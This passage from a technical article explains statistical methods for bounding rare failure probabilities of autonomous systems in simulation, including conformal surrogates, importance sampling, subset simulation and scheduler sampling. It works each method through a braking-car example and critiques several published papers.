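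With $n$ calibration runs and an allowed error rate $\varepsilon$, the margin $d$ is the $k$-th smallest of the $n$ errors, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil.$$

For 50 calibration runs and $\varepsilon = 5\%$, $k$ is 49, so $d$ is the second-largest error. The robustness of a new random run then lies within $\hat\mu(x) \pm d$ with probability at least 95%. The new run's error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking among the calibration errors, so this holds for any distribution and any surrogate, although a bad surrogate makes the margin wider.

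To label a region, the method finds the lowest and highest predictions in it. If the lowest prediction minus $d$ is positive, the region is "safe", and if the highest plus $d$ is negative, it is "unsafe". Otherwise the method splits the region and repeats this with new runs. Fan and colleagues tried this on a car too weak to drive straight up a hill, with its starting position and speed as inputs. Three ways of splitting regions each labelled about 89% of the starting conditions safe and 11% unsafe. The most efficient needed 364 regions at 100 simulations each, or at least 36,400 runs. The same number of uniformly sampled runs would estimate a failing volume of 11% to within about 0.3 percentage points, but wouldn't directly map which starting conditions fail.

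The 95% is an average over inputs. If 5% of runs are on wet roads, the surrogate could be wrong on every wet road and right everywhere else, and the guarantee would still hold. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee for each input is much stronger and hard to achieve without further assumptions.

The 95% is also an average over calibration samples, which matters more for a safety claim. Nineteen calibration runs are enough for $\varepsilon = 5\%$, with the largest error as the margin. If a bug that the surrogate missed makes slightly more than 5% of runs fail, none of the 19 runs will trigger it in about 38% of calibrations. The margin then stays small, and the method can falsely claim that the region is safe with a probability of at least 95%. To reduce the chance of such a false claim to 5%, the engineers need 59 calibration runs, the same number that the zero-failure rule requires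 for a 5% limit. The surrogate doesn't reduce this number, and training it requires additional runs.

Fan and colleagues say their guarantee has an advantage over statistical model checking because it doesn't depend on the number of samples. That independence holds only if the margin may be infinite. With fewer than 19 calibration runs, $k$ exceeds $n$ at the 95% level, so no finite margin qualifies. Yet they report results for several glucose-control problems at 95% with only 10 simulations per region. Splitting those 10 equally leaves five calibration errors, and the largest of the five covers a new run only five times in six on average.

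Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Verification using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, compare the method with two risk measures from finance. Value-at-risk is a percentile of the outcomes, here the robustness level that all but the worst 5% of runs reach. Conditional value-at-risk is the average over that worst 5%, so it also reflects how bad the failures are. Qin and colleagues estimate both from random runs and check whether these measures give the same verdict on a region as the conformal interval. Agreement would be reassuring but wouldn't validate either verdict, because a sample percentile is only an estimate and has no confidence level by itself. Their printed formula for conditional value-at-risk integrates over the milder outcomes instead of the worst ones, so repeating the comparison would require working from the definition.

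Another version of conformal prediction does attach a confidence level to the calibration sample. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, argue that several papers wrongly used it to certify safety. They object that the method can reach its stated confidence by sometimes predicting "safe or unsafe", which is always correct but gives engineers no information. They recommend ordinary confidence intervals such as Clopper-Pearson.

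The recommendation is sound, but the objection goes too far. In the example, there are two calibration runs, and the method predicts "safe" unless both fail. Suppose the engineers fix a limit $E$ beforehand and claim $p \le E$ only when the prediction is "safe". If $p$ is above $E$, they make a false claim with probability $1 - p^2$, which is less than $1 - E^2$, the error rate that the method allows. If the prediction is uninformative, they make no claim, as after a failed zero-failure test. Choosing the limit after seeing the data needs a further argument, which the Clopper-Pearson interval already provides without a surrogate.

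### What 1,500 clean runs can support

The table compares what engineers can claim from 1,500 runs without a failure, depending on how they chose the inputs.

| Choice of inputs | Claim |
|---|---|
| An optimiser chose all of them | no bound on $V$ or $p$ |
| An optimiser chose 1,350, and 150 were uniformly random | $V \le 2\%$ with 95% confidence |
| Part-X | an estimate of $V$ that depends on the Gaussian processes |
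| Independent runs for a conformal surrogate, 750 of them for calibration | at best, a new run falls outside the margin 0.13% of the time on average |
| Uniformly random | $V \le 0.2\%$ with 95% confidence |
| Random from the operating distribution | $p \le 0.2\%$ with 95% confidence |

Uniform sampling gives the strongest claim about $V$ that doesn't depend on a model of the robustness. It works equally well with three inputs or forty, and whether the robustness is smooth or has jumps. However, 0.2% may still be far too high.

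A bound on $V$ can sometimes be turned into a bound on $p$. If the density of the operating distribution is at most $c$ times the uniform density everywhere, then $p \le cV$. For the braking car on the range from −6 to 6, $c$ is about 4.8, so 1,500 uniformly sampled runs without a failure limit $p$ to about 1%. With fourteen independent inputs of this kind, $c$ would be $4.8^{14}$, over three billion, and the bound would be useless. Engineers who know the operating distribution should therefore sample from it directly.

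Testers can still use an optimiser within the same budget if they make the random runs first. For example, they could make 1,000 random runs, then 500 guided runs starting from the lowest robustness values found so far. If none of the random runs fails, they limit the failure probability to 0.3%. The guided runs may still find a failure that the random runs missed, but this would not invalidate the bound. ConBO-LS, an optimiser entered in the competition, already samples 100 points before it begins to steer. If those points are independent and uniform and none of them fails, they limit the failing volume to 3%.

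## Estimating very small failure probabilities

A million random runs of the braking car contain about 100 failures, the number needed to estimate $p$ with a relative standard error (the standard error divided by $p$) of 10%. Zuev (2015) gives the same figure in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*. More generally, estimating $p \approx 10^{-r}$ with a 10% error takes $10^{r+2}$ runs (*High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, 2026). Estimating a failure rate of one in a billion this precisely would take 100 billion runs, or over 3,000 years at one run per second.

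Rare-event estimation can need far fewer runs because it makes failures more common in the sample and then corrects for this. The corrected estimate is unbiased, but a single estimate can still be badly wrong without any sign of it in the results.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the engineers draw inputs from a proposal distribution $q$ instead of the operating distribution $\pi$. They then weight each failure by how much more or less likely it would have been in use. The method follows from multiplying and dividing by $q$:

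$$p = \int_{\text{failing } x} \pi(x)\,dx = \int_{\text{failing } x} \frac{\pi(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{failing } x_i} w(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{\pi(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The estimate is right on average for any $q$ that gives every possible failure some chance of appearing.

For the braking car, the engineers could keep the normal shape of the perception errors but centre them on 3.72 instead of 0. About half the runs then fail. The weight is $w(x) = e^{-3.72x + 6.92}$, so a failure at 3.72 counts as about a thousandth of a failure, and one at 4.72 counts as 0.00002. The number of runs needed for a 10% relative standard error is

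$$n = \frac{1}{0.1^2}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_q[w^2 \text{ over failures}]}{p^2} - 1\right) \approx 100 \times 4.2 = 420,$$

compared with a million for plain sampling. The engineers don't know the 3.72 threshold beforehand, so they would first have to find it.

A proposal that causes more failures isn't necessarily better:

| Centre of the proposal | Share of runs that fail | Runs for a 10% relative standard error |
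|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain sampling) | 0.01% | 1 million |
| 3.72 | 50% | 420 |
| 5 | 90% | 910 |
| 7 | 99.95% | 79,000 |

Most of the car's real failures happen just above 3.72, but a proposal centred on 7 rarely produces them. Those it does produce get weights much larger than $p$, so each one makes the estimate jump. A run at 3.8, for example, has a weight of 0.12, over a thousand times $p$.

The ideal proposal is the distribution of the failures themselves, in proportion to how likely they are in use. Every weight would then equal $p$, and a single run would give the exact answer. But writing down that distribution requires knowing $p$. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, measure how far a proposal is from this ideal. They show that in many settings the estimate becomes reliable at around $e^D$ runs, where

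$$D = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(x)}{p\,q(x)}\right], \quad \text{averaged over real failures.}$$

For the braking car, $e^D$ is 10,000 under plain sampling and about 4 with the proposal centred on 3.72. With that many runs, the estimate starts to have the right magnitude. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 times as many runs in this example.

### When the sampler misses a failure region

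Suppose the braking software has a second bug. It treats very short distance readings as sensor glitches and ignores them, so the car also fails to brake when the perception error is below −3.5. This happens about 2.3 times in 10,000 runs, which raises the true $p$ to about 3.3 in 10,000.

Engineers who still centre their proposal on 3.72 will almost certainly never see an error below −3.5, because the chance of one in any given run is about 3 in 10 trillion. After 420 runs they report a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of 0.1 in 10,000, but the true value is over 20 standard errors away. Repeating the test with new random seeds or running it for a year gives the same answer.

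The estimate is still unbiased, because extremely unlikely but huge estimates raise the average to the true probability. If one of the 420 runs landed at −3.5, for example, it would get a weight of about 456 million, and the estimated "probability" would be over a million.

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove that this problem is general. They consider a standard normal input with failures above $\gamma$ and below $-k\gamma$, where $k$ is between 0 and 3, and a proposal centred on $\gamma$. The braking car is the case $\gamma = 3.72$ and $k = 0.94$. As $\gamma$ grows, the true relative error grows exponentially, but with any moderate number of runs the estimate settles on the probability of the upper region alone, and the error measured from the sample looks acceptable. Chatterjee and Diaconis also warn against using the variance of the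 sampled weights to judge whether an estimate has converged. The problem also arises in newer work on estimating how often language models produce rare outputs, where *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls it under-coverage.

The table gives the number of runs that each of four proposals would need to reach a true relative standard error of 10% on the car with both bugs.

| Source of the perception errors | Runs needed |
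|---|---|
| Operating distribution | 300,000 |
| Normal centred on 3.72 | 540 trillion |
| Half centred on 3.72, half on −3.5 | 480 |
| Half centred on 3.72, half from the operating distribution | 420,000 |

A sampler that covers both regions is over 600 times as efficient as plain sampling, while one that misses the second region is far less efficient than plain sampling. The last row shows a defensive mixture, which draws half its runs from the operating distribution, so $q$ is always at least half of $\pi$ and no weight can exceed 2. The mixture saves no runs here, but it limits the loss of efficiency when there is a failure region that the engineers don't know about.

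### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method finds a proposal automatically, by moving it towards failure in stages. Clarke and Zuliani brought it to statistical model checking in 2011. On the original braking car, with one bug and a proposal of the form "normal with centre $\theta$", it works like this:

1. Draw 1,000 errors from the operating distribution, simulate them, and keep the 10% with the lowest robustness. These are the errors above about 1.28.
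2. Move the centre to the weighted average of the errors kept,

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum w(x_i)\,x_i}{\sum w(x_i)},$$

which is about 1.76.

3. Draw 1,000 errors from the new proposal and repeat. The lowest 10% now lie above 3.04, and the centre moves to about 3.32.
4. In the next round, more than 10% of the runs fail. Keep all the failures, which moves the centre to 3.96, and use that proposal for the final estimate.

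The search takes 3,000 runs, and the final proposal again needs about 420 more.

On the car with both bugs, the method usually finds only one of them. Distance readings that are too short make the car brake early, so a run with an error of −3 has 6.7 metres to spare and looks like one of the safest in the sample. Its robustness gives no sign that a slightly larger error would cause a crash. The first 1,000 runs have a 21% chance of including a failure with an error below −3.5, but there is almost no chance of finding one once the centre has moved to 1.76.

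Experiments show the same weakness even when robustness points towards both kinds of failure. Arief and colleagues tested a two-input problem with two dominating points, which are the most likely failures in their own part of the input space. With a single normal distribution as the proposal, the cross-entropy method found only one of the points and underestimated $p$ by about half, even though its measured relative error was mostly below 5%. With a mixture of two normals it did well, but someone testing a real system wouldn't know to use two.

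Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, adapt many proposals so that different ones can cover different failure regions. They weight each input $x$ by dividing $\pi(x)$ by the average density of all the proposals, not just the density of the one that produced $x$. An input that is unlikely under its own proposal then doesn't get a huge weight if another proposal covers it. They report more accurate estimates from fewer samples than competing methods on problems with several kinds of failure. Using many proposals makes missing a failure region less likely but doesn't rule it out.

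### Splitting and subset simulation

Splitting avoids choosing a proposal. It breaks a rare failure into a series of fairly common steps. Let $F_1$ be the set of inputs that come somewhat close to failing, $F_2$ the set that come closer, and so on up to $F_m$, the inputs that fail. Since each set lies inside the one before,

$$p = \Pr(F_1)\,\Pr(F_2 \mid F_1)\cdots\Pr(F_m \mid F_{m-1}).$$

Each conditional probability in the product is large enough to estimate with a modest sample. The engineers Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced subset simulation in 2001 for structures such as tall buildings in earthquakes. The method chooses the nested sets as it runs. *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) traces the idea to the much older technique of importance splitting.

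For the braking car with one bug, the engineers start with 1,000 random runs and keep the 100 with the lowest robustness, all below about 2.44 metres, so the first factor in the estimate is 0.1. They then generate 900 more inputs from the same set using a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, in which each sample is a small random change to the previous one. An acceptance rule keeps the sample in proportion to the operating distribution, and the engineers reject any change that takes the robustness back above 2.44. The lowest 10% of the new sample have a robustness below 1.39, and the lowest 10% of the next are below 0.63. In the fourth sample about 10% of the runs fail, so the estimate is $0.1^4$, or 1 in 10,000.

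This takes 3,700 runs. If the samples were independent, the relative standard error would be 19%, compared with about 165% for 3,700 plain random runs. In practice the error is larger, because each nudged input resembles the one it came from. The main advantage is that each further factor of ten in rarity adds only one step. A failure rate of one in a billion would take nine steps and 8,200 runs, with a relative standard error of at least 28%.

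According to *An energy-based model approach to rare event probability estimation* (2023), choosing the sets from the data makes the estimate slightly too high on average, and this bias shrinks as the samples grow. Overestimating the failure probability would be harmless in a safety test, but Arief and colleagues found that splitting underestimated $p$ by 30% to 40% on their two-input problem. Like the cross-entropy method, splitting relies on robustness to guide sampling, and it would discard the braking runs with errors near −3 at the first step.

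In *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026), 21 practitioners at a large car maker assessed recent research on testing self-driving systems. One of the methods learned a distribution of traffic scenarios from recorded driving, then used subset simulation to estimate the failure probability. The practitioners said they already used similar techniques, but that the high dimension of their scenario spaces was a key limitation and even simple scenarios needed many parameters. They also questioned whether generated scenarios were realistic. These views come from a single company, but the difficulty with many inputs is well known in the research literature.

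### Deep-PrAE's upper bound

To address undetected underestimation, Arief and colleagues proposed Deep-PrAE, which estimates an upper bound on $p$ instead of $p$ itself. It learns a region that contains every failure, then estimates the probability of that region. If the region is larger than necessary, the result is too high, which is the safer error.

Learning such a region from a limited number of runs requires an assumption about its shape, called orthogonal monotonicity: if an input fails, then every input that is at least as extreme in all its coordinates must fail too. The car, for example, crashes when fog density and road wetness are both above 0.5. Because it passes at a fog density of 0.4 and a wetness of 0.9, it must also pass whenever neither value is higher. One passing run therefore proves a whole rectangle safe. A set of passing runs proves the union of their rectangles safe,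 but inputs outside that union might fail.

The union's edge has many corners, and covering each with its own normal distribution would make the sampler inefficient. Deep-PrAE therefore trains a neural network on the passing and failing runs to learn a smoother boundary. It then adjusts the network's threshold until everything the network classifies as safe lies inside the proven rectangles. An optimiser finds all the dominating points of the remaining region, and the final sampler is a mixture of normals centred on them. This last stage needs no further simulation, since it only checks whether each sample falls inside that region.

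On the two-input problem, where $p$ was as small as $4 \times 10^{-24}$, the bounds always contained the true value, even though the first-stage samples came from the version of the cross-entropy method that had missed a dominating point. The rectangles alone also gave valid bounds, but these were up to 100 times looser than with the network. Arief and colleagues then tested a simple driving model following a human driver who changed acceleration at random 15 times in a minute. The network reduced the number of dominating points from 5,644 to 42, and the bounds were again much tighter.

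The guarantee depends on the shape assumption. Arief and colleagues describe the driving example as close to monotone, so their theorem doesn't strictly cover it. The braking car with both bugs breaks the assumption more seriously. Deep-PrAE assumes all failures lie on one known side of normal conditions, so engineers who expected trouble only when obstacles seem too far away would never sample the negative errors. More generally, software that switches between modes can easily fail in moderate conditions and pass in extreme ones.

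### Choosing disturbances step by step

Importance sampling becomes harder as the number of inputs grows, because the weight of a run is a product of factors, one for each input. Suppose a run has 1,200 independent, normally distributed inputs, and the proposal shifts the mean of each by a tenth of a standard deviation in a direction that has no effect on failure. The average squared weight then rises by a factor of $e^{0.01 \times 1200}$, or about 160,000.

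Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, reduce the problem by choosing the disturbance one time step at a time. A neural network looks at the current state $s_t$ of the system and gives a normal distribution for the next disturbance $x_t$. The weight of a run is

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{d(x_t \mid s_t)}{q(x_t \mid s_t)},$$

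where $d$ is the distribution of disturbances in use. The network can leave the disturbances almost unchanged until the moment when they matter. On an F-16 ground-collision avoidance system, it learned to distort the measured roll angle just before the controller began to pull up, which delayed the manoeuvre.

Using the state as an input also helps the network cover multiple kinds of failure. A pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, and the network learned to push it further in whichever direction it was already leaning. The cross-entropy method, which used a fixed distribution for each time step, learned to push only one way.

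The table gives the average size of the error, as a percentage of the true failure probability, over ten trials of 50,000 runs each.

| System | Failures per 100,000 runs | Random numbers per run | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2.0 | 20 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 5.9 | 500 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 | 40 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
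| F-16 | 6.6 | 1,200 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

On the pendulum problem, the cross-entropy method's estimates were 54% too low on average, close to the 50% expected from missing one of two equally likely failures. They varied by only about 5 percentage points between trials, so repeating the trials would not have revealed the error. Plain sampling had larger errors, but its estimates varied so much that they would have been clearly unreliable.

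The errors of the state-dependent method may be even smaller than they look, because the "true" probabilities used for comparison are also estimates. Delecki and colleagues computed them from 10 million random runs. For the pendulum, only about 196 of those runs failed, which gives the estimate a relative standard error of 7%. However, the method provides no confidence level, and if the failure probability of a system were unknown, engineers could not check that the network had found every kind of failure.

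### Bounds for a finite number of runs

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, from April 2026, adds a confidence level. The method first searches for failures, using a Gaussian process to choose the runs, and draws a shape around the region where they seem to occur. It then samples from a defensive mixture that takes a share $\alpha$ of its inputs from that region and the rest from the operating distribution. No weight can exceed $W = 1/(1-\alpha)$. With confidence $1-\beta$,

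$$p \;\le\; \bar Z + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V \ln(2/\beta)}{N}} + \frac{7\,W\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)},$$

where $\bar Z$ is the importance sampling estimate from $N$ new runs and $\hat V$ is the sample variance of the weighted results. (This is the version in the paper's proof. The theorem itself prints the square root over both terms by mistake.)

The bound is sound even if the search missed a failure region. In the paper's test on a simulated quadrotor, the learned region left out some failures. A million runs at a confidence level of 99.9999% gave a bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from ordinary random sampling and a true failure probability of about 1.37%. The gain is modest. Neither of the paper's experiments involves a rare failure, since its other test system, an adaptive cruise control, also fails in nearly 1% of runs.

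For a rare failure, the last term of the bound makes it loose. For the original braking car, with a half-and-half mixture centred on 3.72 and 95% confidence, 420 runs give an estimate of about 1 in 10,000 but a bound of 4%. Reducing the bound to 3 in 10,000 takes about 88,000 runs. Plain sampling with a Clopper-Pearson bound can reach the same limit with about 26,000 runs if no more than three fail, which happens 74% of the time for this car. The mixture is worthwhile only when the engineers need a very tight bound. Getting within 1% of the true $p$ takes about 21 million runs with the mixture and about 270 million with plain sampling.

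The bound is loose because the engineers haven't ruled out failures elsewhere. If they knew that no error below 3.7 could cause a failure, they could sample only from the normal centred on 3.72, and no failing run would have a weight above 0.0011. The same formula would then give a bound of 1.5 in 10,000 after 420 runs. Most of the reduction in runs from importance sampling therefore depends on knowing where failures can't occur.

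An importance sampling estimate therefore counts as a guarantee when three conditions hold. First, the engineers must know the operating density, because they need it to compute every weight. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) explicitly assumes this. Plain sampling doesn't require it and works with any source of random scenarios, even one with no formula for how likely each scenario is. Second, the engineers need a limit on the weights, or at least on their variance, that comes from the design of the proposal and not from the sample. Third, the proposal must cover every important failure region. A defensive mixture automatically meets the last two conditions, but it covers unknown regions only as fast as plain sampling would.

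The guarantee also requires engineers to choose the proposal before the final runs and leave it unchanged. If they adjust it after seeing those runs, or include runs from the search, they lose the independence that the formula assumes. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which estimates very small error rates of language models, combines the cross-entropy method with a defensive mixture. The mixture limits the weights, but a bound like the one above would still need fresh samples from the final mixture.

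### Building a sampler from falsification results

Falsification can supply the regions a sampler needs. Suppose a search on the car with both bugs returns counterexamples at 5 and −4. The engineers look for the most likely failure near each one and find 3.72 and −3.5. They then draw fresh runs from a mixture of the operating distribution and normal distributions centred on these two points. The search can use any method, because the weights correct for where the proposal puts its runs. The same could be done with the nine collisions Warner and colleagues found for a commercial truck planner.

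Moss and colleagues combine search and estimation in this way, and wrote in 2023 that their method was supplementing the certification of machine-learning components for an autonomous cargo aircraft. For deterministic systems, however, they compute the final estimate from a surrogate model rather than the real system, evaluating the surrogate on a grid of 250,000 points and weighting the results by the operating density. Their figure of 0.0058 for the runway detector is therefore the surrogate's failure probability, and it is accurate only if the surrogate has the failure regions in the right places. Running the detector itself on new inputs drawn from a defensive mixture could check the figure.

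No search can guarantee that it has found every failure region. Falsification tools and adaptive samplers tend to miss the same regions, because both usually use robustness to choose where to sample next. In the braking car example, a search that starts near zero would move towards 3.72 and away from −3.5. A sampler built from its results would then find failures only above 3.72, which would appear to confirm that there are no others.

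Random runs can bound the probability of failures that the search has missed. If the engineers draw 29,956 inputs from the operating distribution and see no failure outside the regions they already know, then with 95% confidence all the unknown regions together have a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. Failures inside the known regions don't affect this test, since the sampler accounts for them separately. On the car with both bugs, engineers who knew only about the first would almost certainly discover the second, because 29,956 random runs contain about seven failures from it on average. But bounding the unknown failures requires exactly as many runs as the zero-failure rule, however good the sampler is.

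## Whether the simulated probability holds in the real world

After 29,956 random runs without a failure, the engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the braking car fails in at most 1 simulated run in 10,000. The same claim about cars on the road needs more evidence, because real conditions, other drivers, the car's physics and later software versions can differ from what the engineers simulated.

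### When real conditions differ from the simulated ones

Let $\pi_{\text{sim}}$ be the density of the inputs that the engineers simulated and $\pi_{\text{real}}$ the density of those the car meets in use. The difference between the two failure probabilities is

$$p_{\text{real}} - p_{\text{sim}} = \int_{\text{failing } x} (\pi_{\text{real}} - \pi_{\text{sim}})\,dx \;\le\; \int_{\pi_{\text{real}} > \pi_{\text{sim}}} (\pi_{\text{real}} - \pi_{\text{sim}})\,dx \;=\; d.$$

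The inequality holds because the worst case is the one where the car fails on exactly those inputs that are more common in reality. The quantity $d$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. It follows that

$$p_{\text{real}} \le p_{\text{sim}} + d.$$

A distance of 0.01 raises a bound of 0.0001 to 0.0101, about a hundred times higher. The engineers can't prove a tighter bound without knowing more about the mismatch. For example, if 1% of real drives take place in a kind of fog that they never simulated, and the car always brakes too late in it, the real failure probability is almost exactly 0.0101.

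A gentler result holds if no input is much more common in reality than in simulation. If $\pi_{\text{real}}(x) \le c\,\pi_{\text{sim}}(x)$ everywhere, then

$$p_{\text{real}} = \int_{\text{failing } x} \pi_{\text{real}}\,dx \le c \int_{\text{failing } x} \pi_{\text{sim}}\,dx = c\,p_{\text{sim}},$$

so with $c = 3$ a bound of 1 in 10,000 becomes 3 in 10,000.

The two results can differ a lot. Suppose the real perception errors have a standard deviation of 1.1 instead of 1. The car then fails 3.6 times in 10,000. The distance $d$ is 0.046, so the additive bound is nearly 5%. The ratio of the densities grows without limit as the errors get larger, but it stays below 8 for errors between −5 and 5. Larger errors occur only about 5 times in a million. Together these give a bound of 8 in 10,000, a little over twice the true value.

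Both calculations need the size of the shift, which is often not known beforehand, as *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) points out. Measuring it can take many recorded drives. To show with 95% confidence that conditions missing from the simulation occur in at most 1 in 10,000 drives, engineers need 29,956 recorded drives without any such condition, by the zero-failure rule. They can reuse those recordings for later software versions. If they also claim 95% confidence for the simulated runs, they can claim only 90% for the combined bound.

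A system can also change its own operating distribution. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) deals with power grids, where a surrogate model that needs little compute screens for single equipment failures that would overload the rest of the grid. The controller affects the grid's operating point, so a certificate calibrated on historical data may not hold once the controller is running. Reweighting the old data would require the ratio of new to old densities, which is unknown, so the paper's method calibrates on a fresh sample from the new conditions. Similarly, a car whose new software follows other cars more closely will meet short gaps more often than they occur in old recordings.

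### Fitting the distribution and its tail

Engineers can extract scenarios from recorded traffic in sources such as the Waymo Open Dataset and nuScenes (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2025). They then typically describe each event, such as a car cutting in, by a few numbers like speed and gap, and fit a distribution to those numbers.

The recordings determine the middle of that distribution, but the tail depends mostly on the formula the engineers choose. Among 1,000 recorded perception errors, the expected number above 3.72 is 0.1. The table shows how much the braking car's failure probability depends on the tail.

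| Real perception errors | Failures per 10,000 drives |
|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 (as simulated) | 1 |
| The same, but glare makes errors five times larger in 1 drive out of 1,000 | 3.3 |
| Student's t with five degrees of freedom, scaled to standard deviation 1 | 24 |

If glare occurs in one drive in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that recordings from 1,000 separate drives include none. More flexible methods of fitting a distribution to the recordings don't remove the problem. Kernel density estimation, for example, puts a small bell curve on every recorded value and adds them up, so the tail beyond the largest recorded error depends on how wide the engineers made the curves. Extreme value theory gives a better-founded formula for the tail, but it still extrapolates. It would be prudent to calculate the failure probability under several tails that fit the recordings and report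 the highest.

### Combining results from simple scenarios

Real drives combine many situations, and the mix varies from city to city. In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) simulate a straight road, an intersection, a roundabout and a curve separately, then calculate what would happen on routes made up of these parts, so they don't have to simulate every combination.

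If a route contains one piece chosen at random, the calculation is just a weighted average. Sequences are harder, because a car may enter the intersection faster or slower than it did in the separate intersection runs, and because the requirement may depend on what happened earlier. For the requirement "no more than one near-stop", the method keeps a record $q$ of how many near-stops have occurred so far. After a straight road followed by an intersection, the probability of record $q'$ is

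$$\Pr(q') = \sum_q \Pr(q)\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\text{run } i \text{ takes } q \text{ to } q']\;\frac{o_q(s_i)}{\iota(s_i)},$$

where $\Pr(q)$ is the probability of record $q$ at the end of the straight road and $s_i$ is the state in which intersection run $i$ began. The density $\iota$ describes how the intersection runs began, and $o_q$ how cars with record $q$ leave the straight road. The fraction is an importance-sampling weight, and the method estimates both densities by kernel density estimation. (The printed formula divides by the number of runs that go from $q$ to $q'$, which would make every unweighted share equal to 1. Dividing by all $n$ runs corrects this.)

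Pomalapally and colleagues tested a neural driving controller on seven routes with four requirements each. They compared the combined estimates, made from 1,000 runs per piece, with estimates from 1,000 direct simulations of each route. The table gives four of the 28 results.

| Requirement | Route | Met, by direct simulation | Met, by combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most one near-stop | straight, intersection | 66.5% | 67.1% |
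| At most one near-stop | curve, straight, intersection, straight | 53.8% | 61.6% |
| Never slow for more than three steps | curve, intersection, straight, intersection, curve | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| Eventually steers hard for three steps | straight, then the other three in random order | 31.0% | 42.6% |

The difference averaged 3.9 percentage points over all 28, and the largest, in the last row, was 11.6 points. Sampling error in the direct estimates explains some of this, since 1,000 runs leave a margin of up to about 3 points. But on the five fixed sequences, the combined estimate overstated safety in nine of ten results for the two safety requirements. Pomalapally and colleagues trace the largest difference to the joins between pieces, where the start of one piece may not match the end of the one before.

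With 15 minutes of simulation time, the combined estimates differed from their own 1,000-run values by an average of 2.9 points, and the direct estimates differed from theirs by 3.9. These differences measure how quickly the estimates settle, not how accurate they are. When both methods had the same total computing time, the averages were nearly equal, at 3.8 points for the combined estimates and 3.9 for the direct ones. The combined method saves time mainly by using one set of runs for every route.

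That makes the method useful for comparing designs early in development. It can't yet support a limit of 1 in 10,000, because an error of 4 percentage points is 400 times that limit. The weighting also works only if the intersection runs cover the conditions in which cars leave the straight road. If cars leave it at 30 metres per second and no intersection run started above 20, weighting can't make up for the missing runs.

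### Choices without probabilities

Some parts of a scene have no known probabilities, such as what an unfamiliar driver or a malicious attacker will do. A simulation needs a rule for making these choices, but Hartmanns, Sedwards and D'Argenio (2017) warn that assuming one gives results that aren't the true minimum or maximum probabilities. The easiest rule is to choose uniformly at random, as some statistical model checkers do by default.

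Suppose the driver ahead either brakes or doesn't in each of ten successive seconds, and one of the 1,024 possible sequences makes the automated car crash. If a simulation decides each second's action by a fair coin toss, the probability of a crash is 1 in 1,024. But a driver who wants a crash, or who habitually brakes in that pattern, causes one every time. The simulated probability is an average over all sequences, and the worst case can be far higher.

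In *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues (2014) search for the worst case by sampling schedulers. A scheduler is a complete rule for making the choices the model leaves open, given everything that has happened so far. There are far too many schedulers to list, so the method represents each one by a single random integer. At every choice, it hashes this integer together with the history of the run, and the result determines which option to take. The same scheduler therefore always makes the same choice after the same history, while a separate random generator handles the events that do have probabilities.

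The method then estimates the failure probability under each of $M$ schedulers and reports the highest. For a margin of ±0.01 at 99% confidence, Okamoto's bound requires 26,492 runs for one scheduler. For the margin to hold for all of 4,000 schedulers at once, each needs 67,937 runs, or about 270 million in total. D'Argenio and colleagues cut this to 1.2 million by repeatedly discarding the less promising half of the schedulers and dividing the runs among the rest. On a model of a virus spreading through a network, their estimates of the highest infection probability were within 0.01 of the true maximum. On a self-stabilising algorithm, where near-worst schedulers are rare, some estimates were off by more than the stated margin.

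The 99% covers only the schedulers in the sample. In the braking example, each sampled scheduler has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing the fatal sequence, so a 95% chance of finding it requires about 3,070 schedulers. With twenty choices instead of ten, it requires about 3 million. Like falsification, scheduler sampling can therefore show that the worst case exceeds a limit, but not that it stays below one.

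A true upper bound on the failure probability requires access to the model. In *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction*, D'Argenio, Hartmanns and Petri (2026) compute one for systems built from random timers, such as machines that break down and undergo repair. They divide each timer's possible durations into intervals, draw an interval at random, and let an adversary choose the exact duration within it. The adversary is then at least as powerful as in the original system, so the maximum failure probability cannot be lower. The method doesn't apply to a black-box driving simulator.

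With a black box, the engineers can list behaviours and test each one. If ten driver behaviours each complete 29,956 runs without a failure, they can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000 under every one of them. They don't need to divide the 5% among the ten tests, because the claim is false only if some behaviour exceeds the limit, and that behaviour would have less than a 5% chance of passing its own test. By contrast, when a team tests successive versions and ships the first to pass, every extra test adds a chance of error. The claim about the ten behaviours doesn't cover any other behaviour, including switching between the ten during a run.

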